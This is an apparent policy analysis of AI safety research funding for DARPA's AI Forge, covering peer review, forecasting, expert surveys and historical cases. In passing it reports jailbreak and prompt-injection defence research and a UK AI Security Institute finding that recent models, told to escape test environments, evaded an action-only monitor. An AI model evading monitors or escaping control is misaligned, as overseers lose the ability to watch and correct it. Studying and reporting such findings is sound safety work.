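Suppose the verifier proves that the first term is at most one in a billion, but the engineers are only 99% sure they haven't left out anything important. They can then guarantee only that the risk is below about 1%. To do much better, they would need very strong evidence about the real world, and Butler and Finelli's calculations show how hard such evidence is to get from testing.

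Specifications are a problem too, since "don't harm society" is much harder to define than a distance of ten metres.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model needs only as much detail as the specification requires, and that it can err on the side of caution. The drone's engineers don't have to predict the wind if they prove that the drone is safe in any wind up to 80 kilometres an hour and ground it in stronger winds. But too much caution makes a system useless. If the world model allows every pedestrian to sprint in any direction at any moment, the drone may never be able to fly over a city.

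Supporters can also argue, probably correctly, that AI will greatly reduce the work by writing the proofs and drafting the world models. But making proofs easier to write doesn't show that a world model is accurate. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a research area but acknowledges that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct".

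It also describes a more limited approach, in which researchers turn part of what an AI system has learned into ordinary code and verify that code. This may work for tasks such as steering a rocket, which a physicist can usually write a program to do, but it won't work for tasks that people can't describe exactly, such as recognising their own mother.

The replies are convincing for machines that do a narrow job under well-understood physical laws. They are much weaker for a general assistant, because the harm it does often depends on how people react to it. ARIA's decision to start with cybersecurity tools such as a proven firewall fits this distinction.

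### Worst cases and ordinary use

Most of these theorems prove that some failure must exist, without showing that anyone will run into it. Computer scientists believe that no efficient method can find the best solution to every large scheduling problem, yet airlines routinely produce good timetables. Similarly, users may never notice that a chatbot fails on one prompt in a trillion.

Attackers make this less reassuring, because someone who finds a rare failure can use it thousands of times. But the difficulty of finding one still matters. Encryption is useful even though an attacker could in theory guess the key, because guessing would take far too long. A defence that increases the time an attack takes from ten minutes to several weeks will stop many attackers, even if a theorem rules out stopping them all.

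The hallucination result differs in predicting frequent errors in ordinary use. These errors also have a clearer remedy, since developers can train models to abstain and decide how many unanswered questions to accept.

Theorems can help a funder question ambitious proposals. If a team promises a filter that needs little compute and will stop every attack on any model, it should explain which of Ball and colleagues' assumptions it avoids. DARPA wants groups of agents that nobody can manipulate into catastrophic failures. This may be achievable if the design prevents the agents from taking catastrophic actions at all, but probably not if it depends on nobody ever fooling them. None of these theorems explains why agents still give such inconsistent results on the same task, so better methods may fix that.

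## How well experts predict research results, and what they predict for AI

Mathematics can show that some goals are impossible, but not how likely research is to achieve the others. Funders have to rely partly on experts to estimate those odds. In medicine, experts have been somewhat better than chance at picking successful projects, but much too optimistic about their own. Specialists in AI reliability and security expect useful progress in many areas, though they are less hopeful about several of the problems that AI Forge is meant to solve.

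### Review scores and later results

When scientists apply to NIH for a grant, a committee ranks their application against others on a scale from 0 (best) to 100. Two economists, at Harvard and Boston University, checked whether these scores predicted the results of about 137,000 grants that NIH funded from 1980 to 2008. They compared grants that the same committee had reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's past publications, experience, earlier grants and university. Grants with scores about ten points worse had 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents. The reviewers had apparently noticed something in the proposals that the applicants' CVs didn't show.

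Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with a percentile score of 20 or better, because NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Among these grants, the score accounted for only about 1% of the variation in citations. If NIH had funded only the half with the best scores, it would have funded 58% of the grants that went on to be in the top half for citations, compared with 50% if it had chosen at random. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 17% never received a citation.

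Both analyses can be right. A 15% difference in average citations matters to an agency that funds thousands of grants, but results vary so much that it helps predict little about any one grant. The typical grant in the economists' data earned 116 citations, while a few extremely successful ones raised the average to 291. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers only pick out the best fifth of applications, and that the agency then choose among those by lottery or according to its own priorities.

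Both analyses cover only funded grants, so they don't test how well reviewers reject bad proposals. They also measure research output, and a much-cited paper on a disease may still do nothing for patients.

### Whether reviewers agree

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, copied NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement about which applications were better. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), an earlier presentation of the project, reports agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08. Reviewers then persuaded one another in discussion, which raised agreement within each panel to 0.67. But agreement between panels was −0.05, so a different panel would have reached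 a different answer.

NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. That made the test hard, because telling excellent proposals from good ones is harder than telling good ones from bad.

Studies that include weaker proposals find more agreement, though still not much. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, measure reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from the applications themselves. For a single reviewer, earlier studies put it between 0.17 and 0.37. If one reviewer has reliability $r$, the average score of $n$ reviewers has reliability

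$$R_n=\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

At the Austrian Science Fund, $r$ was 0.26. Using three reviewers would raise reliability to 0.51, and nine would be needed to reach 0.75, the usual standard for good reliability. Hesselberg and colleagues found average reliability between 0.50 and 0.65 in their own data, which covered 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Only about 3% of the disagreement came from reviewers who were consistently harsh or lenient, so replacing them would do little to improve reliability.

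Adding reviewers makes the average score more consistent, but nine experts can still make the same mistake. An agency such as DARPA can sensibly use reviewers to reject seriously flawed proposals, but it shouldn't put much weight on small differences in score between strong ones.

### Scientists forecasting clinical trials

Clinical trials are a good test of forecasters because they have clear results. For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues asked the leaders of 4,443 new trials to estimate the chances of three events in their own trial. Only 740 replied, and not all of their trials had results in time for the analysis.

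| Event | Trials | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The main result favours the treatment | 104 | 60% | 43% | 0.25 |
| The trial recruits enough patients | 281 | 79% | 43% | 0.38 |
| The trial finishes on time | 536 | 72% | 13% | 0.52 |

The Brier score here is the average squared error, so lower is better. Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25. The investigators did no better than that at predicting the scientific results, and much worse at predicting recruitment and timing, which they partly controlled. A forecaster who used the success rate of past trials to predict timing would have scored 0.14.

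Their forecasts were still somewhat informative. When one trial succeeded and another failed, the leader of the successful trial had given the higher probability about 76% of the time. A funder could use such forecasts by lowering them all and comparing them with one another.

Experts also struggle to predict the results of other people's trials. *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?* (Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues) collected forecasts from 137 cancer specialists about trials in their own specialties. Kimmelman, Mandel and Benjamin (2023) reviewed this study and four related ones, and concluded that individual experts' forecasts are often uninformative, but that expert forecasts often contain some signal, especially when combined.

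Averaging helps for a mathematical reason. If $n$ experts give probabilities $p_i$ with average $\bar p$, and the result is $y$ (1 or 0), then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-y)^2=(\bar p-y)^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

The left side is the experts' average squared error. The first term on the right is the squared error of their average forecast, which can't be larger. If two experts give a trial a 30% and a 90% chance of success and it succeeds, their squared errors are 0.49 and 0.01, which average 0.25. Their average forecast, 60%, has a squared error of 0.16. But averaging can't remove a bias that all the experts share, such as optimism about finishing on time.

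### Forecasts of AI research

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four AI benchmarks. A year later he compared their forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
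| CIFAR-10 pictures under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters underestimated progress on all three measures of ability, in one case enormously, and overestimated progress on robustness. This is worrying for a funder, because AI systems may become powerful sooner than experts expect and secure later than they expect. But there was only one robustness forecast, and it missed by less than four percentage points. Researchers passed the forecast level of 70.4% in February 2023, about eight months later than predicted.

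Language models may predict research results better than people do. Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues (2024) gave 171 neuroscientists pairs of summaries, one real and one with altered results, and asked which was real. The neuroscientists were right 63% of the time, and language models 81%. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues set a task closer to a funder's problem, predicting which of two research ideas, such as two ways to jailbreak a model, would do better on benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, 25 human experts were right 49% of the time, no better than chance, and a specially trained model 64%.

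Wen and colleagues' system was 77% accurate on a wider set of published ideas and about 64% accurate on unpublished ones. Ordinary frontier models of the time did no better than chance. A funder could use such a system to decide which of two defences to test first. The funder still wouldn't know whether either defence will stop attackers, because the system only predicts which will do better, and both could be bad.

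High scores in this field can also be misleading. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, gives an F1 score of 0.847 for one system's predictions about late-stage clinical trials. F1 combines the share of predicted successes that were real with the share of real successes that the system found. If 70% of the trials succeeded, a program that predicted success every time would score 0.82.

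### What 53 specialists expect

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, provides the most detailed evidence on what experts expect from AI reliability and security research. Of the 515 researchers invited between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 took part. Roughly half were academics, and most of the others worked in industry or for non-profits.

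The survey divided the field into 105 areas. Respondents chose the broad categories they knew about, then rated the areas within them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on two statements:

- Importance: solving the area's main challenges and putting the solutions into use would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
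- Tractability: an extra $10 million or so over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25. They ranked the 76 areas that at least three people had rated on both questions. The table lists the top five, followed by six lower-ranked areas close to AI Forge's topics.

| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
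|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| 4 | Monitoring agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| 5 | Testing hacking skills | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
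| 13 | Checking and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 7–8 |
| 15 | Controlling untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 | 4 |
| 36 | Defending against poisoned data and backdoors | 3.75 | 3.75 | 14.06 | 4 |
| 51 | Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injection | 3.75 | 3.25 | 12.19 | 4 |
| 60 | Analysing a model's features and circuits | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 6–7 |
| 65 | Robustness to small changes of input | 3.25 | 3.00 | 9.75 | 4 |

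Most of the top areas are about measuring danger. An excellent test of hacking skills is useful, but it doesn't make the models any less dangerous until somebody acts on the results. The specialists were much less hopeful about direct defences. Prompt injection probably also ranks low because the survey counted only severe harm, and stealing a thousand people's savings through hijacked assistants would cause far less than $10 billion in damage.

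The ranking is fragile because so few people rated most areas. If one of the four people who rated the tractability of defences against prompt injection had given a score two points higher, the area would have risen from 51st place to about 35th. Similar areas also got different ratings. "Defending against poisoning and backdoors" got 3.75 for tractability, while "detecting modified models or poisoned data", which respondents saw under a different heading, got 3.00.

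The promise score also can't be read as an estimate of how much harm the research would prevent. The importance rating is based on researchers solving the whole problem and people using the solution, while the tractability rating is based only on significant progress. A research area could get full marks on both even if everyone expected progress to stop 10% of the way to a solution.

O'Brien and colleagues stress that 52 of the 53 respondents named at least one area that they gave 4 or more on both questions. They call this broad optimism, but it is a low bar. The 53 people made 546 assessments, about ten each. If someone thinks that each area has an independent one-in-three chance of meeting the standard, the chance that at least one in ten does is

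$$1-\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{10}\approx 98\%$$

which is also 52 out of 53. The respondents may have been biased as well, since the organisers mainly invited authors of important papers in each area, who were then rating the case for funding their own field. The clinical investigators were in a similar position. Even so, the result is evidence against the view that the whole field is hopeless, because hardly any of these specialists took that view of the areas they knew.

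### Important areas that need more money

Some areas scored at least 4 for importance but much lower for tractability. The survey's summary puts the number of such areas at eight, but its table of results lists nine.

| Area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling who can reach a model's weights, and how | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Securing the supply of hardware and software | 4.57 | 3.00 |
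| Understanding how language models reason, and their limits | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself elsewhere | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| Encrypting weights and managing the keys | 4.50 | 3.25 |
| Running models inside protected hardware | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Getting a model to reveal what it knows | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| Using weaker AI systems to train stronger ones in stages | 4.00 | 3.22 |

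Only two of these areas averaged below 3, the neutral rating, so "not tractable" is too strong for most of them. One, understanding how models reason, is on the survey's list of the 15 most promising areas. The question was also about $10 million over two years. O'Brien and colleagues think that these areas probably need larger programmes lasting several years, and that governments are well placed to pay for them.

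That makes sense for the computer security areas, where much of the work is building and maintaining systems. Nobody can secure the world's supply of AI chips for $10 million, but people know roughly what to do. In contrast, researchers still lack a reliable method for getting a model to reveal what it knows. More money might produce one, or it might pay for many failed attempts, as it did with HIV vaccines. The survey can't separate these cases because it had no questions about what would happen with $100 million or $1 billion.

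One of the survey's pessimistic ratings already looks doubtful. Resistance to prompt injection has improved a lot since early 2025, although the specialists were only mildly hopeful about it. They may have underestimated how tractable the problem is, or companies may have spent far more than $10 million on it.

### Wider groups of experts

Researchers met again in Singapore in May 2026 to update the research priorities agreed on at the 2025 meeting. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of frontier AI companies and government institutes. The main change was to add the priority of making society more resilient to AI failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention wasn't enough. The group also wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. It considers the science on AI-generated images of child abuse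 fairly mature, for example, and sees adoption as the obstacle.

The group agreed on what matters but gave no probabilities or costs, so its agreement is little evidence of what will work. Its emphasis on resilience does suggest that many of these experts expect some defences to fail.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which people give estimates, see the group's answers and reconsider. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would lead to a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance if governments and companies carried on as usual. If governments and companies instead made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the experts put only five above 10%, but still put all 24 above 5%.

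The five were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. The figure for attacks on AI systems themselves fell below 10% with mitigation. So these experts expect reasonable efforts to reduce the problem AI Forge addresses, but not eliminate it. They weren't asked about research in particular, and mitigation can also mean regulation or using existing methods.

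The numbers look high when put together. If 24 independent risks each had a 5% chance, at least one catastrophe would be about 71% likely:

$$1-0.95^{24}\approx 0.71$$

The risks overlap, so the answers imply a lower figure, and $100 billion is a much lower threshold than a million deaths. People also tend to overestimate small probabilities when they consider many unlikely events one at a time. The drop from one scenario to the other is probably more informative than the exact percentages.

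### Optimists and sceptics

Specialists disagree sharply about some of the most ambitious research. In the 2025 survey, ratings varied most for building AI systems that people can prove safe (the aim of guaranteed safe AI) and for analysing a model's features and circuits (which is central to interpretability). Both sets of ratings typically differed from their average by about 1.7 points on a five-point scale. But respondents largely agreed that it was worth checking whether interpretability methods work and applying them.

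Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is optimistic. He wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, responded to such hopes a few weeks later in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Nanda thinks the methods are worth having as one layer of defence but are unlikely to show with high confidence that a model isn't deceiving people, because researchers can't be sure they have found everything that matters inside it.

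The dispute is partly about how much interpretability needs to achieve. A method that finds seven out of ten hidden problems would greatly help a company fix its model, but would do little to reassure a regulator who needs to know that no dangerous problem remains. Amodei's goal is closer to helping companies fix their models, and it has a target date, so people will soon be able to judge whether it has been met.

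*Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026), a report for the New Lines Institute, argues that machine learning as an approach may never be dependable enough for uses such as aircraft control, where a failure could kill people. It quotes the National Academies' view that the gap between 95% and 99.99999999% safety is "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone".

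In one of its examples, a model has to solve puzzles by planning how to stack blocks. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the standard puzzles in 2024, but only 23.6% of those that needed at least 20 steps. An old-fashioned planning program, which follows explicit rules, solved all of them. The report also describes tests in which researchers changed only the character that separated the examples in a prompt. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's accuracy differed by 45.6 percentage points between the best character and the worst.

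Carchidi proposes spending $1.5 billion over five years on "neuro-symbolic" AI, which combines machine learning with explicit rules. One objection is that this approach is unproven. The reply is that neural networks were once unproven too, and that a government should hedge by funding alternatives while companies invest heavily in machine learning.

The models in these examples are old, and today's agents can complete far longer tasks, so the scores are poor evidence of what machine learning can't do. The argument about guarantees is stronger, because agents have become much more capable in the past two years but only slightly more reliable, and testing can't establish a failure rate of one in ten billion in any reasonable time.

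But engineers don't need every part of a system to be that reliable. An AI model can write a mathematical proof and an ordinary program can check it, so the model's mistakes waste time but aren't accepted. This already combines learning and rules. It works well where a program can check the answer, but much less well for medical advice or a conversation with an angry customer. Carchidi's proposal is therefore a reasonable hedge for aircraft and power stations, but unlikely to make a general assistant dependable.

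### When AI does the research

All these forecasts may be out of date if AI systems can do much of the research themselves. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, using the time a skilled person would need. This length was about an hour in March 2025, when the survey of specialists ended. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that it had reached up to 27 hours for public models and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

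OpenAI reported something similar about its own research in *Research acceleration* (November 2026). When given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, compared with 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

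If $10 million now buys several times as many experiments as in early 2025, the survey's tractability ratings are too low. But academic teams may benefit less than companies. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. AI Forge's smallest projects have a budget of $750,000, so one researcher at that rate could use most of the budget unless DARPA paid for computing separately, as it did in the first cycle.

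Faster experiments also don't speed up a whole project by the same amount. If AI makes a share $a$ of the work $s$ times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the project becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-a)+a/s}$$

If half the work is checking results and AI makes the other half ten times as fast, the project is only 1.8 times as fast. Even if the other half took no time, the project would be only twice as fast.

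There are signs that checking is already holding science back. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., September 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and only about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing. The survey figures are scientists' own estimates, and a longer list of good ideas isn't bad in itself.

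In AI security, poor checking can do more harm than delay. Suppose AI systems propose 1,000 defences a year and ten of them work. If a test passes all the defences that work and 5% of those that don't, about 60 will pass, but only ten of those will work. Proposing 10,000 defences wouldn't improve that proportion, but a better test would. If the test passed only 0.5% of the defences that don't work, about two-thirds of those that passed would work. Researchers have later broken many published defences, which suggests that weak tests are a serious problem in this field.

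AI can also help with the checking. Automated search found some of the attacks that broke recent defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, and success was easy to recognise because the model either obeyed the attacker or didn't. Automated research should therefore help most with problems like jailbreaks and prompt injection, and least where it is hard to tell a right answer from a wrong one, as when an AI system explains why another model behaved as it did.

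AI companies already use AI to oversee other AI systems, including in safety evaluations. The group that met in Singapore warned that people may struggle to understand and verify this oversight. A checking system that shares the researcher's blind spots will approve the same mistakes, and a model that can hide what it is doing may get dangerous work approved. The UK AI Security Institute found in December 2026 that recent models, when told to escape from weak test environments, more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions.

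### Results that arrive too late

Research can also succeed after the systems it was meant for have gone out of use. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, the rate METR gives, it would grow about threefold in the six months between DARPA's reviews of its list of challenges and about tenfold during a one-year AI Forge project ($2^{12/3.6}\approx 10$). A list that stayed fixed for three years would probably be useless by the end.

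TrojAI's detectors fell behind in this way as language models grew. Interpretability may be especially vulnerable to this. Carchidi cites the researcher Grace Kind's argument that a new kind of AI model could send the field back to "square one", although Kind thinks this is unlikely.

Some kinds of research should stay useful for longer. A rule that an email assistant can pay only approved accounts works in much the same way whichever model reads the email. A method for running fair tests also lasts if testers can keep adding harder tasks. A tool that depends on the exact internal structure of today's models needs to be ready quickly, or its developers need a plan for adapting it to later models.

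## Costs of underdelivery beyond the money spent

If an AI Forge project fails, the direct loss is at most a few million dollars. But a disappointing research programme can also lead people to trust systems that are still unsafe, sponsors to give up on a whole field, governments to delay rules while they wait for results, and scarce specialists to spend years on the wrong work.

There is good evidence that people sometimes trust safeguards too much, and that public research money can push up scientists' pay, although the effect on pay probably matters less in AI than it did in defence. The evidence is mixed on whether broken promises cost early AI researchers their funding. The claim that research delays rules rests mostly on argument, because nobody knows when the rules would have come without the research.

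### False assurance

A weak defence can do more harm than no defence if people believe it is strong, because they may remove other protections or use the AI system for riskier tasks.

Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner describe a deadly example in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). The Therac-20, a radiation therapy machine, had separate hardware that prevented overdoses. In a later model, the Therac-25, the manufacturer left out much of this hardware and relied on software instead. In its 1983 safety analysis, the company ignored programming errors and put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion.

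Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died as a result. After the second accident, the company changed some parts and announced that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer, but four more accidents followed. The Therac-20 had one of the same software errors, but its hardware prevented overdoses, and the error only blew a fuse.

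The Therac-25's makers had done too little research, so the case isn't an example of a research programme underdelivering. But a company could easily make the same mistake with an AI agent and remove a safeguard too early. For example, it might stop asking a person to approve each payment because a new filter did well in tests.

Official security certification can mislead buyers too. In 2017, researchers led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that a widely used security chip from Infineon generated weak encryption keys, although the chip had passed demanding official evaluations. Estonia had put the chip in about 750,000 identity cards and had to suspend their digital certificates until the holders updated them. Nobody is known to have exploited the flaw there.

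AI research has already produced false assurance on a small scale. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice even when the advice was wrong. Companies can also advertise better safety scores that mostly reflect a more capable model.

Even a defence that works may lead people to take more risks. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, Sam Peltzman (1975) found that American car safety rules had saved drivers' lives but that extra deaths among pedestrians had cancelled out the gain, apparently because protected drivers took less care. In a later study in Munich, taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them, and their drivers drove more aggressively.

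Other studies have found little evidence that people take more risks when they are better protected. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) found that American seat belt laws reduced deaths and had no clear effect on how carefully people drove. A 2019 review of 23 studies of bicycle helmets found that 18 did not support the idea that helmets make cyclists take more risks. Only two clearly supported it, and both came from the same laboratory. People probably adjust their behavior most to protections that change what they can do, such as better brakes.

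AI defences are more like brakes than helmets in this respect, because a company that trusts its assistant more can give it more work. If a defence cuts the share of attacks that succeed by a fraction $e$, the number of successful attacks stays the same when exposure to attacks grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-e}$$

On Gray Swan's test, attackers succeeded almost two-thirds less often against Claude Opus 5 than against Claude Opus 4.8. If that improvement persuaded companies to connect three times as many assistants to their email, attackers would hijack slightly more assistants than before. DARPA hopes that its AI Forge programme will speed up the adoption of AI.

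The improvement could still be worthwhile even if it led to more hijackings, because the extra assistants would also do useful work. A company that knowingly accepts the risk has not been falsely assured. The harm comes when the company overestimates the defence, or when the losses fall on others, such as customers whose data the assistant leaks.

The best counterargument is that research also exposes weak defences. Academics found the flaw in Infineon's chips after the official evaluators missed it, and *The Attacker Moves Second* broke most of the twelve AI defences it tested. Cutting research would leave weak defences in use, with fewer people checking them. A funder can reduce the danger by paying a separate team to attack each defence before anyone relies on it.

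Companies and governments can also plan for defences to fail. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that AI accidents will keep happening, and that countries that prepare for them may gain more from AI than countries that only develop it faster.

### Loss of support

A programme that promises too much can reduce funding for a whole field, including projects that were going well. The usual example is the "AI winter" of the 1970s, a supposed collapse in support for AI research after a critical British report.

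Britain's Science Research Council commissioned the report from James Lighthill, an eminent mathematician who didn't work on AI. Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, based his conclusions on two months of reading and talking to researchers. He divided the field into three parts:

- Advanced automation, such as machines that read printed text, had made respectable progress, though less than researchers had hoped.
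- Computer models of the brain and nervous system had a similar record.
- Robot building, which was supposed to connect the other two, had been the most disappointing.

Lighthill also wrote that public claims for AI had exceeded what most researchers expected, and criticised the "lamentable failure of such inflated predictions". The council published the report in 1973. According to the usual account, British support for AI then collapsed and American funders also lost confidence.

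Disappointing results made the cuts easier to defend, but may not have been the main reason for them. Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM) that the council commissioned the Lighthill report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in Britain. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) cites research by the historian Jon Agar showing that Lighthill received a strong steer about what to conclude.

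American funding changed largely because of the Vietnam War. Many people worried that the military had too much influence over universities, and in 1969 Congress restricted the Pentagon to research with a direct military use. The National Academies' *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* treats this law as the most important outside pressure on AI funding. Lighthill's report also led the Pentagon to set up its own review, and DARPA then moved money out of robotics. But DARPA's funding for the three leading university centres didn't fall much.

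Interest in AI also kept growing. Haigh found that membership of the main American association for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. That growth doesn't fit a general collapse, although membership doesn't measure research funding, and the well-known laboratories may have suffered while the field grew elsewhere.

One American programme ended because its sponsor thought it had failed. In 1971 DARPA began spending $3 million a year on computers that could understand continuous speech. The manager had wanted a vocabulary of 10,000 words, but his advisers settled on 1,000, spoken in a quiet room by a few people. Five years later a system called HARPY came close to meeting these goals and may have exceeded them. But there had been no full agreement at the start on how to test the systems, and some DARPA managers judged that the programme had missed its objectives. DARPA cancelled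 the planned five-year continuation.

DARPA returned to speech recognition on a large scale in 1984, this time with tests that the agency and the researchers had agreed on. The National Academies trace Dragon's dictation software, a leading product of the 1990s, to work at Carnegie Mellon under the cancelled programme. The dispute over testing may therefore have interrupted a successful line of research. AI Forge could face a similar dispute, because it has no numerical targets and its managers don't trust the existing benchmarks.

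Broken promises explain the AI slump that began in the late 1980s better than the one in the 1970s. Federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, partly because of DARPA's ambitious Strategic Computing programme. Companies and investors also invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Many were useful, but they worked only on narrow problems and often failed when conditions changed. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh says the real AI winter began when this bubble burst and lasted two decades.

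But researchers often keep their funding after missing a target. NIH's spending on dementia research rose almost every year as the 2025 deadline approached, and HIV vaccine research received billions of dollars after Clinton's deadline had passed. Britain also returned to funding AI in 1983 with the Alvey programme, a £350 million effort by government and industry to catch up with Japan's Fifth Generation project. A cut can also be the right decision if it moves money from a method that isn't working to a better one.

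Haigh thinks early AI was vulnerable because a few laboratories depended on a few sponsors and had little to sell. Research on backdoors is in a similar position today, so a well-publicised failure could do more damage there than in research on prompt injection, which companies would keep funding.

### Research in place of action

A government that doesn't want to regulate can fund research instead. The research may be excellent, but the problem continues while everyone waits for the results.

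Critics have made this charge about the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP), which Congress set up in 1980 to study acid rain for ten years. Coal-burning power stations were releasing sulphur dioxide, which made rain more acidic and damaged lakes. According to the National Academies, the American and Canadian governments had already agreed in 1980 that the best protection was to reduce the pollution. The Reagan administration nevertheless spent most of the decade arguing that scientists needed to learn more before the government imposed expensive controls.

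NAPAP cost more than $500 million. In 1990, before its final assessment came out, Congress passed a law to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by about 10 million tons a year, roughly half of what coal-burning power stations released. Russell says in *NAPAP* that the programme produced an unprecedented body of science but that its influence on the law was "virtually nil". He blames the programme for doing too little to assess what its findings meant for policy and for communicating them late and badly. He also blames politicians who wanted a law more than a full explanation.

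Even within the programme, not everyone thought the science called for fast action. In *Acid Rain*, Kulp, a former research director of NAPAP, called the bills before Congress a "crash effort". But the law Congress passed worked well. According to the White House's *Acid Rain Program Benefiting Environment, Human Health*, NAPAP later reported that emissions had fallen much further than the law required, at a fraction of the predicted cost. If Congress could have passed a similar law a few years earlier, the delay did a lot of harm.

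It isn't clear that NAPAP caused the delay. The Scientist's *Confronting Acid Rain* presents the 1990 law as the programme's legacy, and a decade of research must have made it harder to deny that power stations caused the damage. Politics may explain the timing better. President Reagan opposed new controls, and even without NAPAP his administration could have found another reason to wait. He left office in January 1989, the same month that George Mitchell of Maine, who had long wanted a law against acid rain, replaced Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, as Senate majority leader.

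In a similar case, President Bush announced FutureGen in 2003, a project to build a coal-fired power station that would capture about 90% of its carbon dioxide and store it underground. The Energy Department agreed to pay 74% of the cost, according to GAO's *Clean Coal*. Public Utilities Fortnightly called the project a symbol of the administration's climate strategy and wrote that it helped the government argue that mandatory carbon limits were unnecessary.

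In January 2008 the Department of Energy dropped the original plan for FutureGen, saying that the cost had nearly doubled to $1.8 billion. But it had compared an estimate in 2004 prices with one that included inflation up to 2017. GAO calculated a real increase of only 39%, according to Chemistry World. Democratic staff in the House of Representatives, who had read thousands of internal documents, concluded that the project had been "nothing more than a public relations ploy". They were criticising a Republican administration, so their view of its motives may be partisan.

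The Obama administration revived the project in 2010 with $1 billion. The estimated cost rose again, to $1.65 billion, and the department withdrew for good in February 2015. By then it had spent about $202 million, according to Fortune's *As the feds pull out, dreams of clean coal fade* (2015), and the alliance of companies had not started building the plant.

FutureGen probably didn't delay limits on carbon by much, because Congress wasn't close to passing them. The Senate voted down a bill to cap emissions by 55 to 43 in October 2003, and it let a later bill die in 2010 even though the president supported limits. The project gave opponents of regulation a useful argument, but they had enough votes without it.

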